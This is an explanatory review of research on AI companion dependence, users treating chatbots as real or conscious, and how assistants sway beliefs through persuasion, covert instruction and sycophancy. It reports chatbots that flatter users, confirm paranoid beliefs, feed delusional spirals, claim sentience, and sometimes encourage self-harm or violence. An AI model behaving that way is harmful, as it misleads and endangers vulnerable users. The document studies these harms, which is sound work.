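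Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. When they replaced their single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness, though Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and warn against firm conclusions.

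Surveys suggest that companion users' relationships with other people are an important factor in whether they become dependent. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on 1,131 users of Character.AI. Overall, intense users seemed to have slightly higher wellbeing. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, intense users seemed to have lower wellbeing, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. But these people are also the most likely to be unhappy already, and a single survey can't show whether the app made things worse.

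In the same survey, people's stated reasons for using Character.AI poorly described what they did with it. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason, while about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or partner. Among the 244 people who donated their chats, more than 80% of the conversations were mainly about emotional and social support.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the same Stanford lab, followed up with Character.AI users after about a year. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and they also used it more for companionship and confided in it more. The researchers conclude that continued use predicts lower wellbeing because people spend less time with others.

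The links are tiny. Someone whose use at the start was one standard deviation above average would, by this route, score about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing a year later. The order of events is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the follow-up, in the same survey as later wellbeing. A person who feels low might well see fewer friends and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same results.

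Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, mostly because others had left the survey website. Heavy users were less likely to return than light users, so the study may have lost the people most relevant to the question of dependence. Of those who returned, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether. This suggests that some established users can leave companion apps within a year, but it doesn't show how hard leaving was for them or would be for those who stayed.

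In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism and the size of a person's social network were among the better predictors.

### How many people are dependent

The most widely quoted estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people.

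OpenAI looked for conversations that suggest attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method could alter the figures considerably. The method can also only detect attachment that shows in what people type. Someone who opens the app as soon as they get home might never mention it. The method could also wrongly flag a user who jokingly writes "I can't live without you" after an assistant fixes a spreadsheet.

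OpenAI's 0.15% and the British trial's 23% measure different things. OpenAI searched a week of ordinary conversations for worrying signs, while Kirk and colleagues counted people whose ratings moved in opposite directions over a month. Neither figure is a count of people with a behavioural addiction.

Questionnaires measure dependence more directly. Fang and colleagues scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5, and the average after the first week was 1.45. Their measure of problematic use, which covers compulsive use and its harms, averaged 1.20, close to the lowest possible score. As expected after only a week of short daily chats, most people in the trial weren't dependent on ChatGPT.

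In a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, people who used a chatbot daily for social and emotional conversation became more attached to it but no more dependent on it. Studies that combine attachment and dependence in one scale will report more dependence than studies that measure them separately.

### The dispute over "chatbot addiction"

Many people on online forums say they are addicted to AI companions. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions, 62% of them from a forum for Replika users, and extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions. They then looked for signs of Griffiths' six components of behavioural addiction.

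The signs varied with the AI's role. Accounts of AI romantic partners often suggested mood modification (38%) or strong attachment (15%), while disruption to daily life came up more with AI "coaches" (25%) and "guardians" (19%). This is a reason not to watch only the romantic apps, since people may involve a coach in their work and family decisions more readily than a romantic partner. But like the figures from Shen and colleagues' Reddit study, these are not rates of addiction. Agarwal and colleagues also sampled Character.AI posts from among the more popular ones, which may be more dramatic than most. Mood modification alone does not show dependence either, since people also use music to improve their mood.

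Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux object to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025). They argue that researchers have borrowed the criteria for drug and gambling problems without showing that ChatGPT users lose control or suffer serious impairment. On such a scale, a programmer who thinks about ChatGPT all day because he uses it for work, and who would be annoyed to lose it, could score as an addict. Researchers did the same with earlier technologies, and treating enthusiasm as an illness can distract from other problems in a person's life.

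The experiments give these critics some support, because ordinary volunteers appear to find a companion app easier to give up than word games. Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept using what they were given. Of those given word games, 62% had, compared with 22% of those given Replika. Only six of the 65 Replika users who replied were still using it.

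Some people may still be addicted. Few people who try gambling develop a disorder either, and a trial that gave 78 volunteers a deck of cards would probably find no cases. In the Reddit posts that Shen and colleagues studied, some people described repeated failures to stop and conflict with work or family, which the critics say are missing. Those accounts are unverified, but they come from the kind of user a three-week trial is least likely to include.

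Clinical evidence about the heaviest users would settle the question. A study would have to find them through usage records instead of forum posts, interview them as a psychiatrist would, and establish whether problems such as lost sleep or a lost job began before or after they started using the chatbot. Companies hold those records. For most people studied so far, "attachment" is a more accurate description than "addiction", and the trials have not shown that attachment does most of them much harm or much good.

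## How a simulated relationship comes to be treated as real

People can grow attached to a chatbot without believing anything false about it, just as they can to a house. Critics who say that AI companions confuse people may have any of four mistakes in mind. A user may think the program is a human being. She may know it is a program but think it has feelings. She may think the relationship is mutual, so that the program would lose something if she left. Or, even if she understands what the program is, she may come to expect from people what it gave her, such as a sympathetic reply at one in the morning.

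### Taking the program for a person

The usual measure of whether a program can pass for a person is the Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing. In its three-party form, a judge chats with a person and a program at the same time and decides which is the person. Judges who can't tell them apart should pick the program about half the time.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gave judges five minutes to tell a model from a real person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 was picked 56% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. GPT-4o, a baseline given no persona, was picked only 21% of the time, about the same as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA at 23%. Fluent writing alone evidently did not fool people, and the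 persona seems to have mattered a great deal.

The time people have to talk with a model also affects whether they mistake it for a person. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant misidentified the model. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions, and the people sometimes mistook models for humans. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listened to spoken dialogues and correctly judged 84% of those between a human and a machine but only 70% of those between two humans. They were therefore more likely to mistake a human for a machine than the reverse.

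None of this shows how often the mistake happens in daily life. It is probably rare among users of personal agents, because someone who opens Replika or ChatGPT knows it is software. But the people an agent contacts, such as a landlord who haggles with Muse by text message, may have no idea that they are talking to software.

Humanlike text affects users even when they know a program wrote it. ELIZA's empty remarks kept reminding users that it was a program, but current models rarely make such remarks, so users have to remind themselves that they are not talking to a person.

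### Thinking that it has feelings

In November 2026, about 17% of American adults thought that some current AI systems were sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). More people saw emotions in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but that share had also fallen back by 2026. Belief in AI sentience has apparently not grown among the public as chatbots have improved, but it may still grow among some heavy users. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, belief in AI consciousness was slightly higher after a month with a warm model.

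Other surveys give much higher figures. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) cites two in which most participants said ChatGPT was conscious. A review of opinion polls in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the public. The choice of word may explain part of the gap. Sentience means having experiences that feel good or bad, while consciousness covers any experience at all, so it is easier to say yes when asked whether an AI is conscious.

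A survey answer may also not express a belief. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the sentence "my chatbot is conscious". Some people say it without treating it as true in their own thinking, perhaps to give the answer that seems expected or to show loyalty to other members of a Replika forum. A user absorbed in a story may treat it as true only while imagining. Someone else may act as if it were true to be safe, because mistreating a conscious being would be worse than being polite to a machine. The remaining attitudes are beliefs, ranging from half-held ones to delusions.

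Someone who believes an idea reasons and plans with it, and keeps it when the evidence goes against it. A user who tells a pollster that her chatbot is conscious, then deletes it to free up storage, probably never believed it. Conversely, as Peters notes, a user can sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it, and surveys miss such reactions.

People tend to see feelings in AI agents for several reasons, including their habit of responding socially to anything that uses language. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford found that people rated a computer more kindly when they entered the rating on that computer than when they used another one, even though neither computer was presented as having feelings.

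AI companions do say things like "I missed you". When a friend says this, it is decent evidence that she did, because people mostly say so when it's true. A language model says it because similar sentences follow similar messages in its training text, or because raters liked it. The sentence is then no longer evidence of the feeling, but listeners instinctively treat it as if it were. A voice probably strengthens the effect by adding tone and hesitation. Direct evidence is thin, though, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom directly studied what causes people to perceive consciousness.

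Marketing also encourages users to treat the relationship as real. Replika's owner advertises an "empathetic friend" that "cares", but says on a help page that Replika is not sentient. Peters calls this strategic pretence, because the company benefits from suggesting that Replika cares and can withdraw the suggestion at any time.

Education offers limited protection against mistaking a simulated relationship for a real one. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in May 2026 that Claude may be conscious. Most experts think that current systems are not conscious, but some regard the evidence as inconclusive, so his suggestion is not obviously a mistake. The confusion lies in being surer than the evidence allows, as a user clearly is when she cancels her holiday so that her companion won't suffer.

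### Thinking that the relationship is mutual

Believing that a program is conscious isn't enough to make a relationship with it seem mutual, because a person could believe this and still think the program doesn't care about her. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) proposes three sources of mutuality. The program replies to what the user has just said. It remembers earlier conversations, or seems to. And it has a stable name, manner and apparent preferences, so there seems to be somebody there. Current AI companions combine all three, whereas a character in a novel can have a personality but can't reply, and ELIZA could reply but normally had no lasting history with anyone.

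*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes and found that 36% agreed that AI cares about their wellbeing and 31% considered it a friend. The survey defined such use broadly, so using a chatbot for amusement was enough to qualify.

The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, also asked people to choose between three descriptions of their relationship with AI. Only 17% picked "somewhat like a friend or confidante", while 45% called it just a tool. Nearly twice as many people reported a friendship when asked about it directly. The word "cares" is ambiguous too, since a customer can say that her bank cares about her without believing that it feels concern.

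People who use AI more often are more likely to believe that it cares about them. Among daily users, 53% agreed that it does, compared with 12% of those who used it a few times a year. People who scored low on sociability were also more likely to agree than those who scored high (46% versus 30%). Frequent use may create the belief, or people who feel cared for may come back more often.

The relationship is partly mutual, since the program responds to what the user says. But the program has nothing at stake, because it doesn't need her and can't be let down. One respondent to the survey wrote that AI doesn't care but "is good at making me feel like it does".

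Knowing that a chatbot isn't real doesn't always remove the sense of obligation to it. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". (The researchers paraphrased all quotations to protect the users.) Several people Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt similarly responsible for their companions.

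### The make-believe account

Such cases may be less irrational than they look, since people often cry over characters in novels. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot users mostly do something similar. They build on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared fiction to children's games. When a child playing doctor uses a cup as a stethoscope, the cup is a prop that determines what is true in the game. A novel is a more elaborate prop. Someone watching a horror film about snakes feels fear because she is imagining snakes, even though she doesn't believe there are any in the room.

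On this account, the chatbot's text is the prop, and the companion is a character the user imagines with its help. The user can love the character without believing that it exists. Several users describe their companions this way. Ayrin, a 28-year-old who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo, said "I don't actually believe he's real", but added that his effects on her life were real. Another woman compared her chatbot to romance novels. A person who used a chatbot to imitate someone who had died "just wanted to pretend it was really him".

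The account has a clear advantage over Weizenbaum's verdict of "powerful delusional thinking" because it explains strong feelings without assuming that millions of people are deluded. It fits the imaginative attitude on Peters' list and what Shevlin calls ironic attributions. Its weakness is that it relies on what people tell interviewers, and someone who half believes her companion is real, and is embarrassed about it, would also say "I know he isn't real."

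### Where the make-believe breaks down

Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots are an unusual kind of fiction. Dostoevsky decided that Prince Myshkin in *The Idiot* has epilepsy, and no reader can change that or warn Myshkin of what is coming. No author had that control over Leo's story. Ayrin chose his personality and told him about her own fantasies, and the program then invented two other lovers for him.

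An interactive story can also be about the user's actual life. When a companion asks about tomorrow's exam, its concern is simulated but the exam is real, so it is hard to tell which parts of the conversation are pretend. This is harder still because the companion is available during dinner and at work, in a window that looks just like the one for messages from friends.

The companion may also claim to be real. Narrators in novels sometimes swear that their story is true, but a companion can also tell a user who has been away that it missed her. Character.AI displays a notice that "everything Characters say is made up", but the character's next message can contradict it. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and suspect that companies make it leaky on purpose, which is part of their case for holding those companies responsible for harm. They think that most users can probably still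 separate fiction from reality, but that children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments are at greater risk.

*Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) gives examples of how simulated relationships can feel real to users. In January 2025, 344 people from two Reddit forums for Character.AI users answered an anonymous survey. One wrote that the conversation was not real but that the character "has always felt real to me". Another said it was "as if c.ai was my real life" and school was just downtime. A third couldn't leave a character who had promised to wait forever, despite knowing he didn't exist.

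Bhat classified 84.5% of respondents as having an "illusion of mutual growth", the feeling that they and their character were developing together. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary users because one of the forums was for people trying to quit, respondents chose to take part, and a single researcher did the initial coding by hand.

Make-believe explains the tears in these accounts better than it explains the decisions. Readers may cry for Anna Karenina, but they don't turn down dates to spare her feelings. Once an imagined premise starts to guide what someone does outside the game, it is not very reassuring that they might still call it pretence. Fiction can also affect what readers do. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of young men killing themselves as its hero does. But a chatbot can adjust what it says next to each user's reactions,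 which Goethe could not do for his readers.

### When the company changes the companion

In early 2023, Replika's owner cut back erotic role-play in the app. According to Voinea and colleagues, the company did this after noticing that its chatbots had sexually harassed users. People whose companions had been affectionate for months now found them cold or evasive, and some wrote on Reddit that they were grieving for a partner. The company later restored the feature for users who had joined before the change.

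Something similar happened with ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Many users objected, including people who had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers but later announced its retirement along with other older models. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, one user compared an update to an unwanted breakup, and another felt that their character had died when it changed after an update.

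Users notice small details in how a character writes, and one wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. Some copied old conversations into new accounts, and one built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool. But moving the text didn't always restore the companion. One user said that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same one, which makes sense if the manner of speaking came from the model and not from the stored history.

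Even if the partner was not real, these users lost a real source of comfort, a routine and a way of talking that they could not get elsewhere, so their grief doesn't prove that they were confused. The episodes do show that a companion is an odd kind of fiction, because the user, unlike a reader who keeps her copy of a novel, shares the story with a company that can rewrite its main character overnight.

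The number of people who grieved is unknown, because the evidence consists of posts by those upset enough to write them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked its respondents how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. These answers may not accurately predict how people would feel if it happened.

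### What is known about teenagers

The September 2026 study by Namvarpour and colleagues is the largest collection of teenagers' own accounts in this area, if the writers really are teenagers. The researchers gathered 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and searched them for signs of attachment, distress and overuse. A language model then picked out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as a stated age or mentions of parents and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. The final set contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

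Because the search looked for trouble, it can't show how common trouble is. Its value lies in the variety of experiences it turned up:

- One user sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat.
- One noticed their personality drifting towards the characters they played, further than they liked.
- One did well in difficult classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.
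- One found it less awkward to try out new pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and learned something about their gender that way.

People can confuse memories of chats with memories of real events without having any false belief about what the chatbot is. The evidence for this is only a handful of posts, and people also confuse dreams and films with real events. Nobody has tested whether chats are more likely to cause this confusion.

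Survey results are less alarming. Nelson (2025) wrote in the Fox News article *Teens increasingly turning to AI for friendship as national loneliness crisis deepens* that a third of American teenagers prefer AI companions to real friends. But the report behind the article, from the charity Common Sense Media, used the phrase "as satisfying or more satisfying" about conversations, which also covers teenagers who like both equally. In a survey described by Dataconomy, 80% of teenagers who use AI companions spent more time with real friends than with chatbots, and 6% spent less. Even so, that 6% could be a large number of teenagers, including many of those who post on Reddit late at night.

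### What carries over to other people

Critics fear that people used to a companion who is always available and never tired will find friends disappointing. One user in the teenage study wrote that the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, and that it was now harder for real people to meet their expectations. One of Bhat's respondents said that Character.AI had helped them open up, but also that they no longer even tried talking to real people.

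The carry-over into real relationships is sometimes welcome. Another user practised romantic conversations with a character and became confident enough to tell a crush how they felt. Such practice could teach patience or impatience, depending on how the character behaves.

Users in both studies described characters that continued with sexual or aggressive behaviour after being told to stop. Namvarpour and colleagues worry that this could also teach teenagers that a refusal is negotiable. The concern is reasonable, but neither study tracked users' later relationships.

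For adults, there are figures on behaviour and opinion but hardly any on expectations. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that one in seven of 2,431 surveyed Americans aged 18 to 30 with a partner chatted with an AI romantic companion. The Wheatley Institute, which published the survey, calls such interactions "counterfeit" because they lack reciprocity. The figure doesn't show whether the chats harmed these couples' relationships or whether unhappy partners were more likely to start them. Among the social users whom Rainie and Husser surveyed, 11% would generally rather talk to AI than to friends or family, while 59% preferred people. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of American adults expect AI to weaken human bonds, but this is a forecast, and the respondents have no special knowledge of the future.

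The belief that AI companions lead people to expect too much of each other still rests on anecdotes. The trials of chatbot use measured loneliness and time spent with others, which can change for many reasons besides expectations. To test the belief, researchers would have to ask people, before and after several months with an agreeable companion, how long a friend can take to reply before they feel let down, or how much disagreement they will tolerate. They would also have to ask a comparison group without a companion.

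## How an assistant can change what its user believes and decides

A user can know that her assistant is a program and still believe what it tells her. It might argue her into a new opinion, or agree with her so readily that she stops questioning the opinions she has. At worst, she and the assistant build up a false belief that takes over her life. Experiments provide good evidence about argument and flattery, but the evidence about delusions is much weaker because researchers can't ethically try to cause them.

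### Arguing openly

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people could change a stranger's mind. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the AI systems moved opinions about 14 points further, the elite debaters 8.3, professional canvassers 6.9 and ordinary people 4.7.

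The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at telling which persuaders had made things up.

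The AI could also persuade people to give money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21p, and the canvassers increased it by about 7p.

Most of this wore off. When participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. But these participants had no history with the AI, while a personal agent has many chances to repeat its message to the same user.

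### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an everyday assistant could change people's minds without telling them it was trying to. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

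Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would be swings of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, if the answers had been votes. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

The covert version had few opportunities to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's app. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the users with the most opportunities had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded.

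Users also seemed to sense that something was wrong. They rated the covert version slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent it about as many messages.

The comparison slightly favors open argument. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, when it was strongest, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall covert effect but less than a third of the effect of open argument.

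These results should reassure anyone who fears that a company could quietly change its users' politics by adding a line to an assistant's instructions. They are less informative about an assistant that someone has trusted for years, because the participants had used theirs for only a month beforehand and rated their trust in it at about 3.4 out of 5. The researchers also did not test a model trained to be more persuasive, which a company could build.

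Most users also seldom bring up politics. The nurse talks about her argument with her manager every night, so an assistant with a bias on that subject would have a chance to influence her each time.

### Taking the user's side

In personal matters, an assistant is most likely to be biased towards what the user already thinks, partly because raters reward agreement during training. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often". The figure seems to be in percentage points, because the human rate was zero for some of the questions. On everyday requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so about 87% of the time if the gap is in percentage points.

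These rates include only replies that took a clear side. The median model did so on 885 of the 3,027 everyday questions, so the 87% doesn't mean nearly all AI advice is flattering.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the models had to choose between two verdicts. Random guessing would have sided with the writer about as often, so this result is clearer evidence of poor judgement than of flattery.

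Their experiments with people are more informative. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was told to treat their behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. People who talked to the agreeable version were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

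The effects were larger when 1,605 other people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, read a single reply, and then wrote to the other person in the story. Of those who read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one.

In the live conversations, participants rated the flattering AI's answers 9% higher, trusted it 8 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Neither a warm, human-sounding style nor being told that a person had written the reply detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Flattery had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and users may well see a machine that way.

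All three experiments compared an AI that took the user's side with one that condemned the user, and none included a neutral adviser, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Some people may have preferred the flattering version only because the other one scolded them. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

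The live experiment also used deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so someone who became surer of herself was not necessarily mistaken. A few minutes after one conversation, the participants reported what they intended to do. Nobody has followed people like the nurse to find out whether months of reassurance lead them to lose friends or jobs.

### Decisions handed over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, which give some idea of how often people let an assistant judge for them. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The paper describes people as "disempowered" when they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values,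 the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A Claude model rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe.

Severe ratings were rare. The most common, for potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

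Some users asked whether a partner was manipulating them, got a confident verdict such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and ended the relationship because of it. Others asked for the exact words to send to someone they were dating, and Claude wrote complete messages, sometimes with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Some of these users came back deeply regretting the message they had sent, saying "it wasn't me".

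The researchers found signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot. The ratings of potential, by contrast, include people who came to no harm. For example, a woman who has already decided to leave her boyfriend may only want help with the wording.

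Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer AI that flatters them, and is another reason to be wary of training on thumbs-up ratings.

The researchers also found that the potential for harm usually stayed about the same throughout a conversation when users asked for moral verdicts or scripts, but usually grew when the conversation risked distorting their picture of reality.

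### How a delusional spiral builds

This growth follows a loop in which the user makes a tentative claim, the chatbot endorses it, and the endorsement gives her the confidence to make a stronger one, which the chatbot also endorses. In some of the Claude conversations, users suspected somebody was watching them and cited a technical glitch or a coincidence as evidence. Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the supposed plot expanded to include relatives, colleagues or intelligence services.

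*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, hypothesizes that chatbots also strengthen the loop by picking up the user's way of speaking and tailoring their replies to what they know about her.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Such cases have led to several lawsuits.

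Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether only a careless thinker could end up like this. They modeled an ideal reasoner, who changes her confidence by exactly the right amount for each piece of evidence she believes she has received.

Suppose the nurse wonders whether her manager wants to get rid of her, but the manager has nothing against her. The manager sends her two messages a day, and each evening her assistant, which can read her work messages, mentions one of them. With the paper's probabilities, a well-disposed manager's messages are friendly 60% of the time and curt 40% of the time, and the reverse is true of a hostile manager's. The nurse starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her manager is hostile, and she assumes that the assistant picks a message at random.

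If the assistant mentions a curt message, her confidence that the manager is against her becomes (0.5 × 3/5) ÷ (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 60%. A second curt message raises it to 69%, and a friendly message cancels out a curt one. An assistant that really picked messages at random would mention more friendly ones than curt ones, so over time she would almost certainly learn the truth.

A sycophantic assistant instead picks whichever of the two messages better supports what she has just said. If she voices her suspicion, it mentions a curt message unless both are friendly, so the probability that she hears a curt one is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. If she says the manager is probably fine, she hears a curt one only when both are curt, which has a probability of (2/5)² = 16%. In the model, someone who is 60% sure of her suspicion voices it 60% of the time, so she hears more curt messages as she grows more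 suspicious.

| Curt messages mentioned, minus friendly ones | Her confidence that the manager is against her | Chance that the next message mentioned is curt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% |
| 6 | 92% | 60% |
| 12 | 99% | 64% |

At first the evidence tends to correct her. But once she has heard three more curt messages than friendly ones, which can easily happen by chance, the next message is more likely to strengthen her mistake than weaken it, even though everything the assistant has told her is true.

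Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened to half of the simulated users when the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent evidence. When one reply in ten was sycophantic, it still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the risk but did not remove it.

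Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them did much better, because they could judge how much to discount what it said. Very frequent flattery misled them less than moderate flattery because it was easier to detect. Selected facts misled them more than made-up ones, probably because the selection was harder to notice.

The remaining risk for these informed users is small. An ideal reasoner who correctly allows for flattery can become 99% sure of a falsehood only about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible. Real users don't reason this well. As Chandra and colleagues point out, even a small increase in risk can affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

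The model also leaves out everyone the user might talk to besides the chatbot. The real nurse could ask a colleague, whose independent opinion of the manager might break the loop. This may be why it is so dangerous to withdraw from friends and family, as Torres did.

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that conflicting evidence doesn't change. But the model's user is an ideal reasoner who would abandon her suspicion if she received enough friendly messages. The model therefore explains how a sensible person can become confidently wrong, but not how anyone becomes psychotic.

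### Chat logs and psychiatric records

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had, and used a language model to classify the messages. About 16% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21%. Nine of the logs involved supposed scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel.

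The paper also reports that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. This includes replies that only summarised what the user had said, as ELIZA's often did, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

The chatbots responded inconsistently when users wrote about harming themselves or others. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm (69 messages), the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or enabled it in 10%. When users wrote about violence towards others (82 messages), the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

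Moore's team included only logs that contained signs of delusion. To find out whether the chatbots' flattery was unusual, they would have needed logs from equally heavy users who stayed well.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers a broader group of 185 people who reported harm. Raters judged that 102 of the reports clearly described delusions, most often grandiose ones, and that the chatbot had validated the belief in about half of those 102. Only 32% of the whole group reported an earlier mental illness, and 6% an earlier psychosis. Chatbots may be harming some people who were previously well, but people often don't report an illness in a survey or have one that was never diagnosed.

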